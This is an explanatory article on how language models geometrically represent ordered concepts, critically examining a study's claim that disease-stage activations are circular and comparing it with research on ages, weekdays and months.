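# How language models represent ordered concepts such as disease stages

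## What does it mean for a language model to encode an ordered concept?

An ordered concept is a set of values with a natural sequence, such as whole numbers, ages, the months of the year or the stages of a disease. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It turns each piece of the text into a long list of numbers and then transforms that list many times. Interpretability researchers study these lists to find out how a model arrives at its output. Each list is a point in a space with up to thousands of dimensions, and for an ordered concept researchers look at how the points are arranged. Texts about stage 1, stage 2, stage 3 and so on give a series of points that may lie along a line, an arc or a circle, or show no visible order.

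Researchers use the word "circular" loosely here. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, applied it to disease progression because the points for late stages came back closer to the points for early ones, which can happen even when the path looks little like a circle.

### From a sentence to a point

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of a later one. A small neural network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector.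 Each adds its result to what is already there, which Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + m_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what attention adds and $m_i^l$ is what the MLP adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. An activation, in the sense that matters here, is its value for one token at one layer: a few hundred numbers in a small model, tens of thousands in a large one.

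Elhage and colleagues observe that because layers only add to the stream, information stays there until a later layer removes it, and different layers can store different things in different subspaces (flat slices of the space, such as a line or a plane). One activation therefore holds many things at once, and the stage of a disease may take up a small part of it. They also observe that the stream has no preferred axes. If we rotated the whole space, along with every matrix that acts on it, the model would behave exactly as before. A single coordinate therefore need not mean anything, so a claim about shape has to rest on distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change.

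A language model produces one activation vector per token at each layer. Researchers who want a single point per sentence usually take the last token's vector. In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole sentence. The alternative is to average the vectors of all the tokens, which gives each token equal weight but includes vectors from tokens that come before any mention of the stage.

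The choice of where to record activations can change the result. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, recorded activations for dates, durations and clock times at the end of the time expression, at the end of the prompt, and at the answer. When they kept the context the same but changed the closing question, they found different shapes in the activations.

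Most studies then average again, over many sentences that share a value, to get one mean activation per value, called the centroid, so nine disease stages become nine points. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, point out that the centroids may line up neatly while the individual activations, which the averaging hides, scatter widely or fall into several clumps.

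Even nine points are hard to visualise in thousands of dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the points linearly onto the directions along which they vary most, labelled PC1, PC2 and so on in decreasing order of variation. UMAP, which Marinescu and his co-authors used for their disease-stage plots, is a non-linear projection designed to keep near neighbours together, but it does not preserve large distances. A linear probe is a linear model that researchers train to predict a label, such as the stage, from the activations.

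### Open and cyclic orders

An open order has two ends, like the course of an illness from health to death. A cyclic order has no ends because its last value is next to its first, as December is next to January. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) distinguish concepts that "wrap around", such as calendar time and the colour wheel, from those that don't, such as historical years and the number line.

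Open and cyclic orders differ in the distance between values. In an open order, values $i$ and $j$ are $|i-j|$ steps apart. In a cyclic order of $n$ values, there are two ways round, and the distance is the shorter one, $\min(|i-j|,\ n-|i-j|)$. January and December are eleven steps apart in an open order and one step apart in a cyclic one.

The order belongs to the concept, and a model's activations need not reflect it, though sometimes they do. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, simple arithmetic problems about weekdays, months, letters and ages. The activations for weekdays and months, which are cyclic, formed loops. Those for letters and ages formed curves with two ends rather than straight lines, and that curvature is enough to cause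 problems.

### Four properties that come apart

Let $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$ be the centroids of an ordered concept at some layer. Statements about the concept's "order" or "circularity" may mean any of the following.

- The order is readable along a direction: there is a fixed vector $w$ for which $w \cdot x_1 < w \cdot x_2 < \dots < w \cdot x_n$.
- The points are distance-monotonic: each later value lies farther from the first value than the one before it, so $\|x_k - x_1\|$ grows at every step.
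- The points show a return: some late value lies closer to $x_1$ than some earlier value does.
- The points form a loop: they follow a closed curve on which $x_n$ is a neighbour of $x_1$, so the gap between last and first is about as short as an ordinary step.

Ignoring ties, a return occurs when distance-monotonicity fails. Any regular loop of four or more values has a return, but values can have a return without forming a regular loop, as a small example shows.

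If nine stages are equally spaced on a 270-degree arc of radius 1, neighbouring stages are 33.75 degrees apart, and the straight-line distance from stage 1 to the stage $k$ steps later is $2\sin(k \times 16.875°)$. The table gives these distances, along with those for a closed loop of nine stages (40 degrees apart) and for two helices, which follow the same arc while rising steadily along a third axis.

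| Distance from stage 1 to stage | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 270-degree arc | 0.58 | 1.11 | 1.55 | 1.85 | 1.99 | 1.96 | 1.76 | 1.41 |
| Closed circle | 0.68 | 1.29 | 1.73 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.73 | 1.29 | 0.68 |
| Helix, climbing 0.1 per stage | 0.59 | 1.13 | 1.57 | 1.89 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 1.90 | 1.62 |
| Helix, climbing 0.3 per stage | 0.65 | 1.26 | 1.79 | 2.20 | 2.49 | 2.66 | 2.74 | 2.79 |

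On the flat arc, stage 9 is closer to stage 1 (1.41) than stage 4 is (1.55), so the late stages return towards the start. But the curve is still far from closed. The gap between its ends is about 2.4 times the distance between neighbouring stages, whereas on the closed circle the two are equal. With nine equally spaced stages, the late stages begin to return once the arc passes 192 degrees, but the arc becomes a loop only at 320 degrees. If "circular" meant only that late stages come back towards the start, it would include every arc between those two angles.

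The stages are still in order along the flat arc, each 0.59 farther along the curve than the last. Straight-line distance misses this because it cuts across the bend. Wurgaft and colleagues measured this effect for the concept of age. Distance along the curve of activations correlated at 0.999 with distance along a matching curve of the model's output probabilities; for straight-line distance between activations, the correlation was 0.36. Some of the 0.999 correlation is probably built in, because distance along a curve drawn through values in order increases with each value, but this doesn't explain the low correlation for straight-line distance.

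No line in the plane of the flat arc puts all nine stages in order, because the projection of a point moving around a circle onto a line reverses direction after at most half a turn. The helices do have a direction that gives the order, which is their axis. On the gentler helix, the stages are in order along the axis, and stage 9 is still nearer to stage 1 (at a distance of 1.62) than stage 5 is (1.89). On the steeper helix, stage 9 is no longer nearer. It becomes nearer again if the helix is projected along its axis, because this produces the flat arc.

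For the gentler helix, a plot of the first two principal components would lose the axis. The plot retains about 99 per cent of the variance, but no direction in it puts the stages in order. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the researcher Chris Olah warned against treating a clean picture in the early components as proof that the rest are noise. The remaining components may give the shape its correct distances.

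Helices do occur in real models. Kantamneni and Tegmark recorded how three models represent the numbers 0 to 99 and modelled the activation for a number $a$ as a linear combination of

$$\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right]$$

with one pair of waves for each of the periods $T = 2, 5, 10$ and $100$. The term $a$ is the axis. In the plane for period 10, the numbers 1, 31 and 41 fall in roughly the same place because they share a last digit, and the digits 0 to 9 go round a ring. Along the axis the same numbers are well apart. In GPT-J, an older open model, PC1 for 0 to 99 is close to a straight line. So "numbers lie on a circle" and "numbers lie on a line" can both be true of one set of activations, depending on which directions one plots.

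Probes can recover a fair amount of a concept's order even when the activations don't have a simple geometry. Bassi and Tomar labelled numbers in web text by order of magnitude and trained probes on the activations of three small open models. On text not used in training, the probes accounted for 54 to 69 per cent of the variation in magnitude. But the centroids needed four or five principal components to cover 90 per cent of their variance, and they showed no clear progression in the PCA plot.

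Bracket nesting depth gave the reverse result. PC1 captured more than 90 per cent of the variance in the middle and late layers, but probes identified the correct depth only 53 to 57 per cent of the time (chance is about 9 per cent). In one of the models, at the plotted layer, depth 0 had its own direction and depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. A good part of PC1 may just reflect the difference between being inside a bracket and outside one.

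Evidence that an ordered concept forms a loop has to come from the distances between the data points, because the researcher adds the curve that joins them. The ring of weekdays, for example, rests on seven centroids. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) joins them with a periodic spline, a smooth curve whose end meets its beginning wherever the points lie, and then tests whether the stretches between days have any meaning in the model. It concludes that the days behave more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than like positions on a continuous ring.

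### Concepts as directions

Most of the tools in this field grew out of the linear representation hypothesis, the simpler idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The hypothesis generalises a pattern found in word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as though gender were a direction that could be added to any word. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 16 papers using the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025.

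If a model represented disease severity as a single direction with evenly spaced stages along it, the four properties would never conflict. The order could be read from the representation, stages further apart in the order would also be further apart in distance, the path through the stages would not turn back or form a loop, and adding the same vector would always increase the represented severity by one stage.

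When stages lie on a curve, the direction from one stage to the next changes along it. On the flat arc, the step from stage 8 to stage 9 points about 124 degrees away from the step from stage 1 to stage 2, so adding the early step to a late stage moves the point partly backwards. Averaging stages 1 and 9 also doesn't give stage 5. The midpoint lies 1.71 from stage 5 and is closest to stages 1 and 9 themselves. Wurgaft and colleagues saw something similar when they moved an activation in a straight line from one weekday to another. The model's probabilities jumped between days that are not neighbours instead of passing through the days between.

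Whether circular weekdays contradict the linear representation hypothesis depends on the version of the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues, following earlier work, separate a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Circular weekdays contradict the strong form, but almost nothing could contradict the weak one, because a defender can always reply that the concept in question isn't one of the features the hypothesis covers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. Olah's notes divide it differently, into the claim that features are one-dimensional and the claim that they add together and scale in strength. A ring contradicts only the first claim, because each point on it can define its own ray from the origin, with strength varying along the ray and meaning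 changing with the angle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) instead places curved representations of smoothly varying concepts, such as temperature, outside the hypothesis.

Olah's distinction is more useful for ordered concepts because a curved path can lie within a flat subspace. Linear tools can still find that subspace, but they can't reliably show that the path is curved. Lee and colleagues propose calling a feature linearly represented when a linear map predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance, for a named model, location and set of inputs. They treat whether the model uses the feature as a separate question.

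Whether the flat arc meets their definition depends on the tolerance and on what the linear map has to predict. The best linear map from position to stage number accounts for 85 per cent of the variance, which would meet a lenient tolerance, but it places stage 9 below stages 7 and 8. A linear map to the arc's two coordinates fits exactly. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) therefore runs its analysis in two steps. It looks first for the subspace, which shows where a model encodes a concept, and then for the shape inside it, which is a candidate for the structure that the model computes with.

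## What has been found about disease stages?

Marinescu and colleagues studied disease progression as part of a broader survey of where models hold medical knowledge. They used five models whose weights anyone can download: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, MedGemma 27B (a version of Gemma with extra medical training), Qwen 32B and GPT-OSS 120B. Their abstract, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, calls the representation of disease progression "non-monotonic and circular at certain layers". Their results show late stages moving back towards the healthy state, but not a loop. Some of this movement may be due to how the researchers worded their test sentences.

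### One sentence per stage

The study covers Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, COVID-19 and COPD (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which lastingly obstructs the airways). For each disease, the researchers prepared nine sentences, one per stage, from good health to death. Every series starts with "Someone is healthy with no symptoms". In the Parkinson's series, the person then develops a mild tremor in one hand, followed by stiffness, trouble with balance and severe tremor. Stage 7 is "Someone is unable to walk without assistance". The person is bedridden at stage 8 and has just died at stage 9. Language models drafted some of the study's prompts, which the researchers edited and a team member with a PhD in clinical neuroscience checked.

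The sentences for Parkinson's, COVID-19 and COPD never name the disease or mention stages, so a model could recover the order only from what it has learned about illness, for instance that mild fatigue usually comes before intensive care. Each stage also has only one sentence, and therefore one point, so if a stray word shifts that point, there are no others to average it with.

Marinescu and colleagues projected the activations at each layer into two dimensions with UMAP. They used 15 neighbours for each point, which is a lot when there are only 36 stages in all. They compared activations by cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors.

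The paper doesn't state whether an activation is the last token's vector or an average over the sentence, or whether each stage's nearest neighbours were found in the full space or among the UMAP coordinates. The second omission matters more because UMAP distorts distances. The study's other scores for the arrangement of points (how tightly diseases cluster, how close the ages come to a straight line) all use UMAP coordinates, so the stage scores may well use them too. The released code presumably shows which methods were used.

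### Which stages come back

The paper reports returns, which it calls "circular patterns", in Llama for all four diseases. For Parkinson's, stage 7 is the closest to the healthy sentence at most layers, excluding stage 2. For COPD, late stages are often closer to the healthy sentence than stages 3 and 4 are. When distance is measured from death instead, Alzheimer's is the clearest case, with stages 2 and 4 the closest to death at many layers.

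These results fit neither an open order nor a loop well. If the Parkinson's stages formed a loop, death would be next to health, and stage 8 would be the next closest on that side. Instead, the path comes near its start at stage 7 and then moves away again. For Alzheimer's, a loop would put the healthy sentence closest to death. Stage 2 nearly fits that pattern, but stage 4 doesn't.

### Two scores and what to compare them with

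To put numbers on the effect, Marinescu and colleagues defined two scores. The first is the closest stage to first stage, or CSFS. For each disease they found the stage closest to stage 1, leaving out stage 2, and then they averaged the stage numbers:

$$\text{CSFS} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{\text{diseases}}\ \underset{k \in \{3,\dots,9\}}{\arg\min}\ d(x_k, x_1)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two points. The closest stage to last stage, or CSLS, is the same average for the stage closest to stage 9, leaving out stage 8. The authors excluded the adjacent stages because their closeness depends on how finely one divides up the disease.

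They treat a low CSFS and a high CSLS as good, so the "best layer" in their tables is the one where the stages look least circular. They don't list the most circular layer, which would have been more useful for their claim.

| | CSFS, best layer | CSFS, mean of layers | CSFS, last layer | CSLS, best layer | CSLS, mean of layers | CSLS, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.25 (layer 0) | 6.96 | 7.50 | 5.50 (layer 74) | 5.08 | 4.50 |
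| Gemma 3 27B | 4.25 (layer 0) | 5.90 | 5.00 | 5.75 (layer 54) | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| MedGemma 27B | 4.25 (layer 0) | 5.72 | 5.00 | 5.75 (layer 52) | 4.66 | 4.00 |
| Qwen 32B | 4.25 (layer 2) | 7.21 | 6.25 | 6.75 (layer 44) | 5.23 | 4.50 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.00 (layer 3) | 6.58 | 7.25 | 6.75 (layer 29) | 5.65 | 5.00 |

The study gives no reference values for these scores, but simple arithmetic supplies them:

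| Arrangement of the nine stages | CSFS | CSLS |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect open order | 3 | 7 |
| Random neighbours | 6 on average | 4 on average |
| Evenly spaced closed loop | 9 | 1 |

The random values are based on each of the seven allowed stages being equally likely to be the closest. With only four diseases, a random score would typically fall about one stage above or below its average.

Compared with these values, the layer averages for CSFS (5.72 to 7.21) look like disorder, since they are far from 3 (perfect order) and nearly as far from 9 (a closed loop). They could also come from a mixture, because two diseases in perfect order and two in closed loops would average 6 as well. The averages for CSLS (4.66 to 5.65) lie between disorder and perfect order. Averaging over dozens of layers doesn't make either result much more reliable, because each layer only adds to the previous layer's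 output and the four diseases stay the same.

The Gemma and MedGemma averages also include some middle layers where, according to the paper, the activations collapse into three or four blobs on the UMAP plot, so the closest stage in those layers may mean very little.

The scores also miss some cases where the late stages curve back toward the first. On the flat 270-degree arc from the previous section, stage 9 is closer to stage 1 than stage 4 is, but stage 3 is even closer, so the arc scores 3 and 7, the same as a straight line. When nine stages are evenly spaced along an arc or circle, CSFS can only be 3 or 9, and it switches from 3 to 9 once the arc reaches 288 degrees.

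### Reading the individual diseases from the averages

Marinescu and colleagues report each single-layer score as the mean of four whole numbers, one for each disease, with a standard deviation. Often only one set of four whole numbers fits both the mean and the standard deviation. Llama's CSFS at the last layer, 7.50 ± 1.12, can come only from 6, 7, 8 and 9. So, leaving out stage 2, the stage closest to health was a late one in all four diseases, and in one of them it was death. GPT-OSS's 7.25 ± 2.05 can come only from 4, 7, 9 and 9. We can't tell from these figures which number belongs to which disease.

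That makes the return in Llama's last layer seem fairly well supported, though random neighbours would produce a mean of 7.50 or more about 9 per cent of the time. It also makes a smooth circle unlikely, because evenly spaced stages on any arc or circle can't produce values of 6, 7 and 8. Those values require a path that is uneven or that passes near its start and then moves away again.

None of the twenty combinations of model and disease fits an evenly spaced loop at the last layer. In such a loop, a disease that scores 9 from the healthy end must also score 1 from the other end. GPT-OSS has two 9s, as a loop would produce, but its last-layer CSLS of 5.00 ± 1.87 can come only from scores of 2, 5, 6 and 7. In the other four models, no disease has both a 9 and a 1. An uneven loop could still fail this check, and there could be a loop at a middle layer that the tables leave out, but the published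 last-layer scores can be explained without one.

The scores measured from death look considerably better at the best layers. Qwen and GPT-OSS both reach 6.75, because stage 7 was the closest to death in three diseases and stage 6 was the closest in the fourth. Randomly chosen neighbours would score that well about once in 480 tries. This is decent evidence that severe stages cluster near death in some layers, even allowing for the fact that these are the best of several dozen layers. The best CSFS scores are weaker evidence of order. Gemma's 4.25 averages scores of 3, 4, 4 and 6, and randomly chosen neighbours would do as well about one time in 19, which is unremarkable for the best of so many layers.

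### Six more medical models, and a change in the numbers

In the latest version of their paper, Marinescu and colleagues added six models built for medicine or the life sciences: OpenBioLLM, PMC-LLaMA, Clinical Camel, Palmyra-Med, Meditron and HuatuoGPT-o1. Their layer averages range from 6.74 to 7.11 for CSFS and from 4.98 to 5.66 for CSLS, so extra medical training doesn't seem to straighten the progression. At the last layer, CSFS ranges from 7.00 to 7.75 and CSLS from 4.50 to 6.50. Again, no disease in any of the six models passes the check for an evenly spaced loop. The best single result is from OpenBioLLM at layer 34, where stage 7 is closest to death in all four diseases.

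These six results are not independent confirmations. Most of the six models are further-trained Llama models, and HuatuoGPT-o1 has best-layer and last-layer scores identical to those of Llama 3.3. Every model also received the same 36 sentences, so a quirk in one sentence would affect all six results.

The scores for the original five models also changed between versions. In the first version, the layer averages ranged from 5.73 to 6.22 for CSFS and from 4.69 to 6.43 for CSLS. At the last layer, Llama's CSLS fell from 6.50, which is close to perfect order, to 4.50, which is close to random. The other rows of the tables stayed the same, and the paper does not explain the change.

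Distances between the activations themselves should be the same every time for a fixed model and fixed sentences. So either the sentences or the calculation changed, or the scores came from a projection that varies from run to run. Either way, a difference of two stages is as large as most of the effects the scores are supposed to detect.

### Could the wording explain it?

In the Parkinson's series, Llama places stage 7 closest to health. This may be because the two sentences are built alike, and have little to do with the severity of the illness. The healthy sentence begins "Someone is", and only stages 7 and 8 begin the same way. Most of the stages between health and stage 7 begin "Someone has".

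The table below gives the words that follow "Someone" in each sentence for three of the diseases. The number in brackets is how many distinct words the sentence shares with the healthy one, including "Someone".

| Stage | Parkinson's | COVID-19 | COPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | is | is | is |
| 2 | has (1) | has (1) | experiences (2) |
| 3 | experiences (1) | has (1) | experiences (1) |
| 4 | has (2) | has (1) | is (2) |
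| 5 | has (2) | has (1) | has (2) |
| 6 | has (1) | has been (2) | requires (1) |
| 7 | is (2) | was (1) | needs (1) |
| 8 | is (3) | experienced (1) | experiences (1) |
| 9 | just died (1) | just died (1) | just died (1) |

Counting shared words, which requires no language model or knowledge of disease, also gives a "non-monotonic" progression. If the closest stage is the one whose sentence shares the most words with the sentence for health, then, leaving out stage 2, the closest is stage 8 for Parkinson's, stage 6 for COVID-19, and stage 4 or 5 for COPD. The average is a little over 6, in the middle of the range that the models produce.

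The same count of word overlap, when starting from death, tends to follow the order of the stages, as the models' results do. The sentence closest to death is stage 6 for Parkinson's, stage 6 or 7 for COVID-19, and stage 4 or 7 for COPD. Here the overlap comes from words such as "severe" and "oxygen", which belong to late stages anyway.

The final sentences overlap with the stage 8 sentences even more. In the COVID-19 series, the stage 8 sentence mentions "multi-organ failure and declining vital signs", and the stage 9 sentence repeats those words after "just died from". The series for the other three diseases also repeat a phrase from stage 8 in stage 9. CSLS leaves out stage 8, so this repetition doesn't directly affect the score, but it pulls the last two points together in any plot and could affect where UMAP places the others.

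Llama's scores at layer 0 also suggest that the wording helps explain why the stages are out of order. The model has done very little processing at that layer, so the activations should reflect the words far more than any understanding of a disease. The stages closest to health there must have been 3, 6, 7 and 9, so the progression was already out of order.

Shared words don't explain everything, though. In the COPD series, the only later sentence that begins "Someone is" belongs to stage 4, yet Marinescu and colleagues report that late stages were often closer to health than stage 4 was. The Alzheimer's results don't fit neatly either. Stages 7 and 9 both contain "severe cognitive decline", which should bring them together, but stages 2 and 4 were the closest to death at many layers. For Parkinson's, word counting picks stage 8, while Llama mostly picks stage 7. Nobody has tested wording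 as a rival explanation on these sentences. Rewriting each stage in many different ways and averaging the results would be a good start.

The order may also be weaker because the prompts don't tell the model that severity matters. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) reports results for linear probes trained to predict ordered labels from the activations of multimodal models, which take images as well as text. One of the datasets, DR, probably contains grades of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. With a neutral prompt, the rank correlation between predicted and true DR grades was 0.255 to 0.365, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. It rose to between 0.756 and 0.758 when the prompt specified the scale and the answer format.

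A probe can detect an order that is barely visible in the distances, so these figures are weak evidence about shape. But they suggest that a model may represent the order of medical grades much more clearly when the task requires knowing that order, which the disease-stage sentences don't.

### What the authors make of it

Marinescu and colleagues find the circularity somewhat surprising and aren't certain what a model would gain from it. They point to earlier findings that models represent weekdays in a circle. They suggest that a useful representation of disease might have every disease start from a common healthy state and, optionally, end in a common state of death. Some diseases would also converge along the way, as when two kinds of protein damage in Alzheimer's both lead to the death of brain cells. They report that Llama met the first two conditions on their prompts, but they found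 no such convergence.

The first result was guaranteed, because the healthy sentence is the same for every disease and the same text always gives the same activation. The second is less certain, because all four final sentences open with "Someone just died from". Even if both results held up with varied wording, they wouldn't explain a circle. The diseases' paths could start together and end together like lines of longitude running from pole to pole, with health and death as far apart as possible.

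The authors also suggest that AI companies could train the effect away, by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \sum_{k=2}^{9} \max(0,\ D_{k-1} - D_k)^2$$

Here there are nine stages, $D_k$ is the distance from stage $k$ to the healthy stage, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A term is above zero only when a stage lies closer to the healthy stage than the one before it. The formula therefore enforces distance-monotonicity, which a gently bent arc would already satisfy. The paper doesn't test whether this return toward the healthy stage harms a model's medical answers. If the return comes from the wording, the penalty would mainly teach the model to separate sentences that happen to look alike.

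On the reliability of their results in general, Marinescu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth to check against. Their defence is that they compared four methods with different assumptions, so that agreement between them should raise confidence. Besides UMAP, they used:

- saliency, which measures how sensitive the model's error is to the weights in each layer;
- lesioning, which removes a layer and has GPT-4o, another language model, rate the damage to the answer;
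- activation patching, which replaces one layer's outputs with those from a different prompt and measures how far the answer moves.

This is a reasonable defence of the study's main results, which concern the layers where knowledge about symptoms, diseases and drugs sits, but it doesn't help with disease progression. The prompt tables list UMAP as the only method for progression, and the layer maps have no entry for progression. The other three methods wouldn't have settled the matter either, because they can show that a layer matters for an answer but not whether the stages in that layer form a line or a circle.

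### Ages, where the wording stays fixed

The study's results for age are a useful contrast because the prompts mostly avoid the problem of stray words. Marinescu and colleagues filled a fixed template with ages from 1 to 100, in versions for "she", "he" and "someone", so only the number changes within each version.

They then fitted a linear regression to predict true age from the two UMAP coordinates, and reported $R^2$, the share of the variation in age that the regression explains. At the best layer, $R^2$ was between 0.98 and 1.00 in all five models. Averaged over layers, it was 0.98 for Llama and GPT-OSS, 0.93 for Qwen, and 0.78 for Gemma and MedGemma. At the last layer, it was 0.98 for Llama and GPT-OSS, 0.90 for MedGemma, 0.63 for Gemma and 0.59 for Qwen.

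The paper nevertheless describes age as non-linear, because the UMAP curves bend and sometimes reverse direction. The two descriptions are compatible, since a hundred ages spaced evenly around half a circle would still give an $R^2$ of about 0.98. A line through the plane can put them all in order. A score that high therefore shows that age is easy to read from the plot, but not whether the ages lie along a straight line or a wide arc.

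The most striking feature is a jump in the predicted ages between 17 and 18, which appears at layer 37 of Llama for the "she" prompts. The authors report a similar jump for "he" and "someone". They think the model has learned to separate teenagers from adults, and they warn that it may have other biases about the younger group. UMAP can create gaps in continuous data, so the size of the jump is uncertain. But there is no particular reason for an artefact to fall at the usual age of legal adulthood in all three sets of prompts, so the jump more likely comes from how the model represents 18.

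A smaller experiment on drug doses is harder to interpret. The researchers gave Llama 50 prompts with potassium chloride doses ranging from 1,500 milligrams to a deadly 20,000. The activations split into two groups in the early layers, but the groups didn't match whether the patient lived or died in Llama's answers. The researchers say they don't understand the split. It may fall at 10,000, where the written number gains a digit, but they don't test this.

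## Which ordered concepts form lines and which form circles?

There is good evidence that weekdays and months form circles in several language models, and Marinescu and colleagues cite the weekdays as a precedent for a circular course of disease. Most of the sequences that researchers have examined that don't repeat lie on a bent curve with two ends. A few have no clear shape, even though a probe can recover their order.

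### Weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for any concept that needs more than one dimension. They found the two circles this way, without looking for calendar concepts specifically.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually far more of them than the space has dimensions, and rebuilds each activation $x$ as a weighted sum of a few. Training minimises

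$$\|x - D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\|_0$$

The matrix $E$ and the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, produce the weights. The columns of $D$ are the directions. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term counts the directions in use, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. In practice, a smoother penalty replaces the count.

Such a dictionary could represent a ring with the two directions that span its plane, but most points would then need both. It can use fewer directions per point by spreading many around the ring, each covering a short stretch. Neighbouring directions on a ring are similar, so Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary's directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the principal components of the result.

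In GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, one group of features responded to days of the week, and its reconstructions lay in calendar order around a ring. Other groups formed rings for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, also had rings for days of the week and months. The ring usually lay in the second and third principal components, while the first measured how strongly the group responded, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

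The researchers chose the plane in which each ring looked clearest, which makes false positives more likely. But chance would rarely put the values in the right order. The seven days of the week can be arranged around a ring in 360 orders, ignoring starting point and direction, and only one is the calendar order. The twelve months have about 20 million possible orders.

The circles also appear without an autoencoder. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is", and at many layers the top two principal components at the weekday or month token showed a circle. Llama solved 29 of 49 weekday problems and 143 of 144 month problems, and Mistral solved 31 and 125. GPT-2 solved 8 and 10, about what guessing would give. So a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic, and finding a circle in the larger models doesn't show whether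 they use it.

With months, it is also easier to check that the shape doesn't come from the wording of the test sentences. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) puts each term into the same set of sentences, such as "The report is due in", and centres the results within each sentence to remove the sentence's own contribution. This can't be done with the disease stages because they have only one sentence each.

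### A test for features that don't split

A two-dimensional shape may just be two simpler features combined. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split them into two parts, $a$ and $b$, in one of two ways. The parts may be statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of place names might be. Or the points may be a mixture of separate sets that are never active together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction.

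Real activations never meet either condition exactly, so the researchers turned them into scores:

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

The separability index $S$ is the lowest mutual information $I$ between the plane's two axes across all rotations of the plane. Mutual information measures how much a point's position on one axis helps predict its position on the other. The mixture index $M$ is the largest share of the points that fits in a thin band across the plane, with $\epsilon = 0.1$. A feature that doesn't split has a high $S$ and a low $M$.

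Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, weekdays ranked 9th on the two scores combined, years 15th and months 28th. A different way of combining the scores ranked weekdays 8th and years 12th, but months only 105th. Engels and colleagues couldn't explain why they found so few other interpretable features of this kind, and they say most such features may need more than two dimensions.

The test doesn't distinguish a loop from an arc. Nine stages on a 270-degree arc would also pass, since no rotation makes the two axes independent and no thin band holds most of the points. For example, the years are an open order, because 1999 isn't next to 1900, yet they ranked above the months both times. A ring in a plot of years therefore can't reflect a repeating cycle, as a ring of months can.

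The evidence that weekdays and months form a true loop is their spacing. Engels and colleagues describe the points as clustering at the corners of a heptagon and a dodecagon, so the step from December to January is about as long as any other. They also looked between the corners and found that, in Mistral, "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" moved it towards Sunday. This seems to conflict slightly with the later argument by Gupta and colleagues that the days are seven separate states, but both could be true. A phrase may push a point part of the way to the next day even if the model doesn't use the positions in between.

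### A circle that training put there

Psychologists often place emotions on a circle, with similar emotions side by side and opposites across from each other. Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026), in *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, show a neat ring of twelve emotions in a language model's embeddings (the vectors it produces for whole texts). But they trained the model to produce it. They added one transformer block to existing models and, for two texts with different emotions, minimised

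$$(e_i \cdot e_j - \cos\Delta\theta_{ij})^2$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the embeddings, scaled to length 1, and $\Delta\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two emotions on the psychologists' circle. The penalty reaches zero only when the similarities match the circle, so the ring shows that the training worked.

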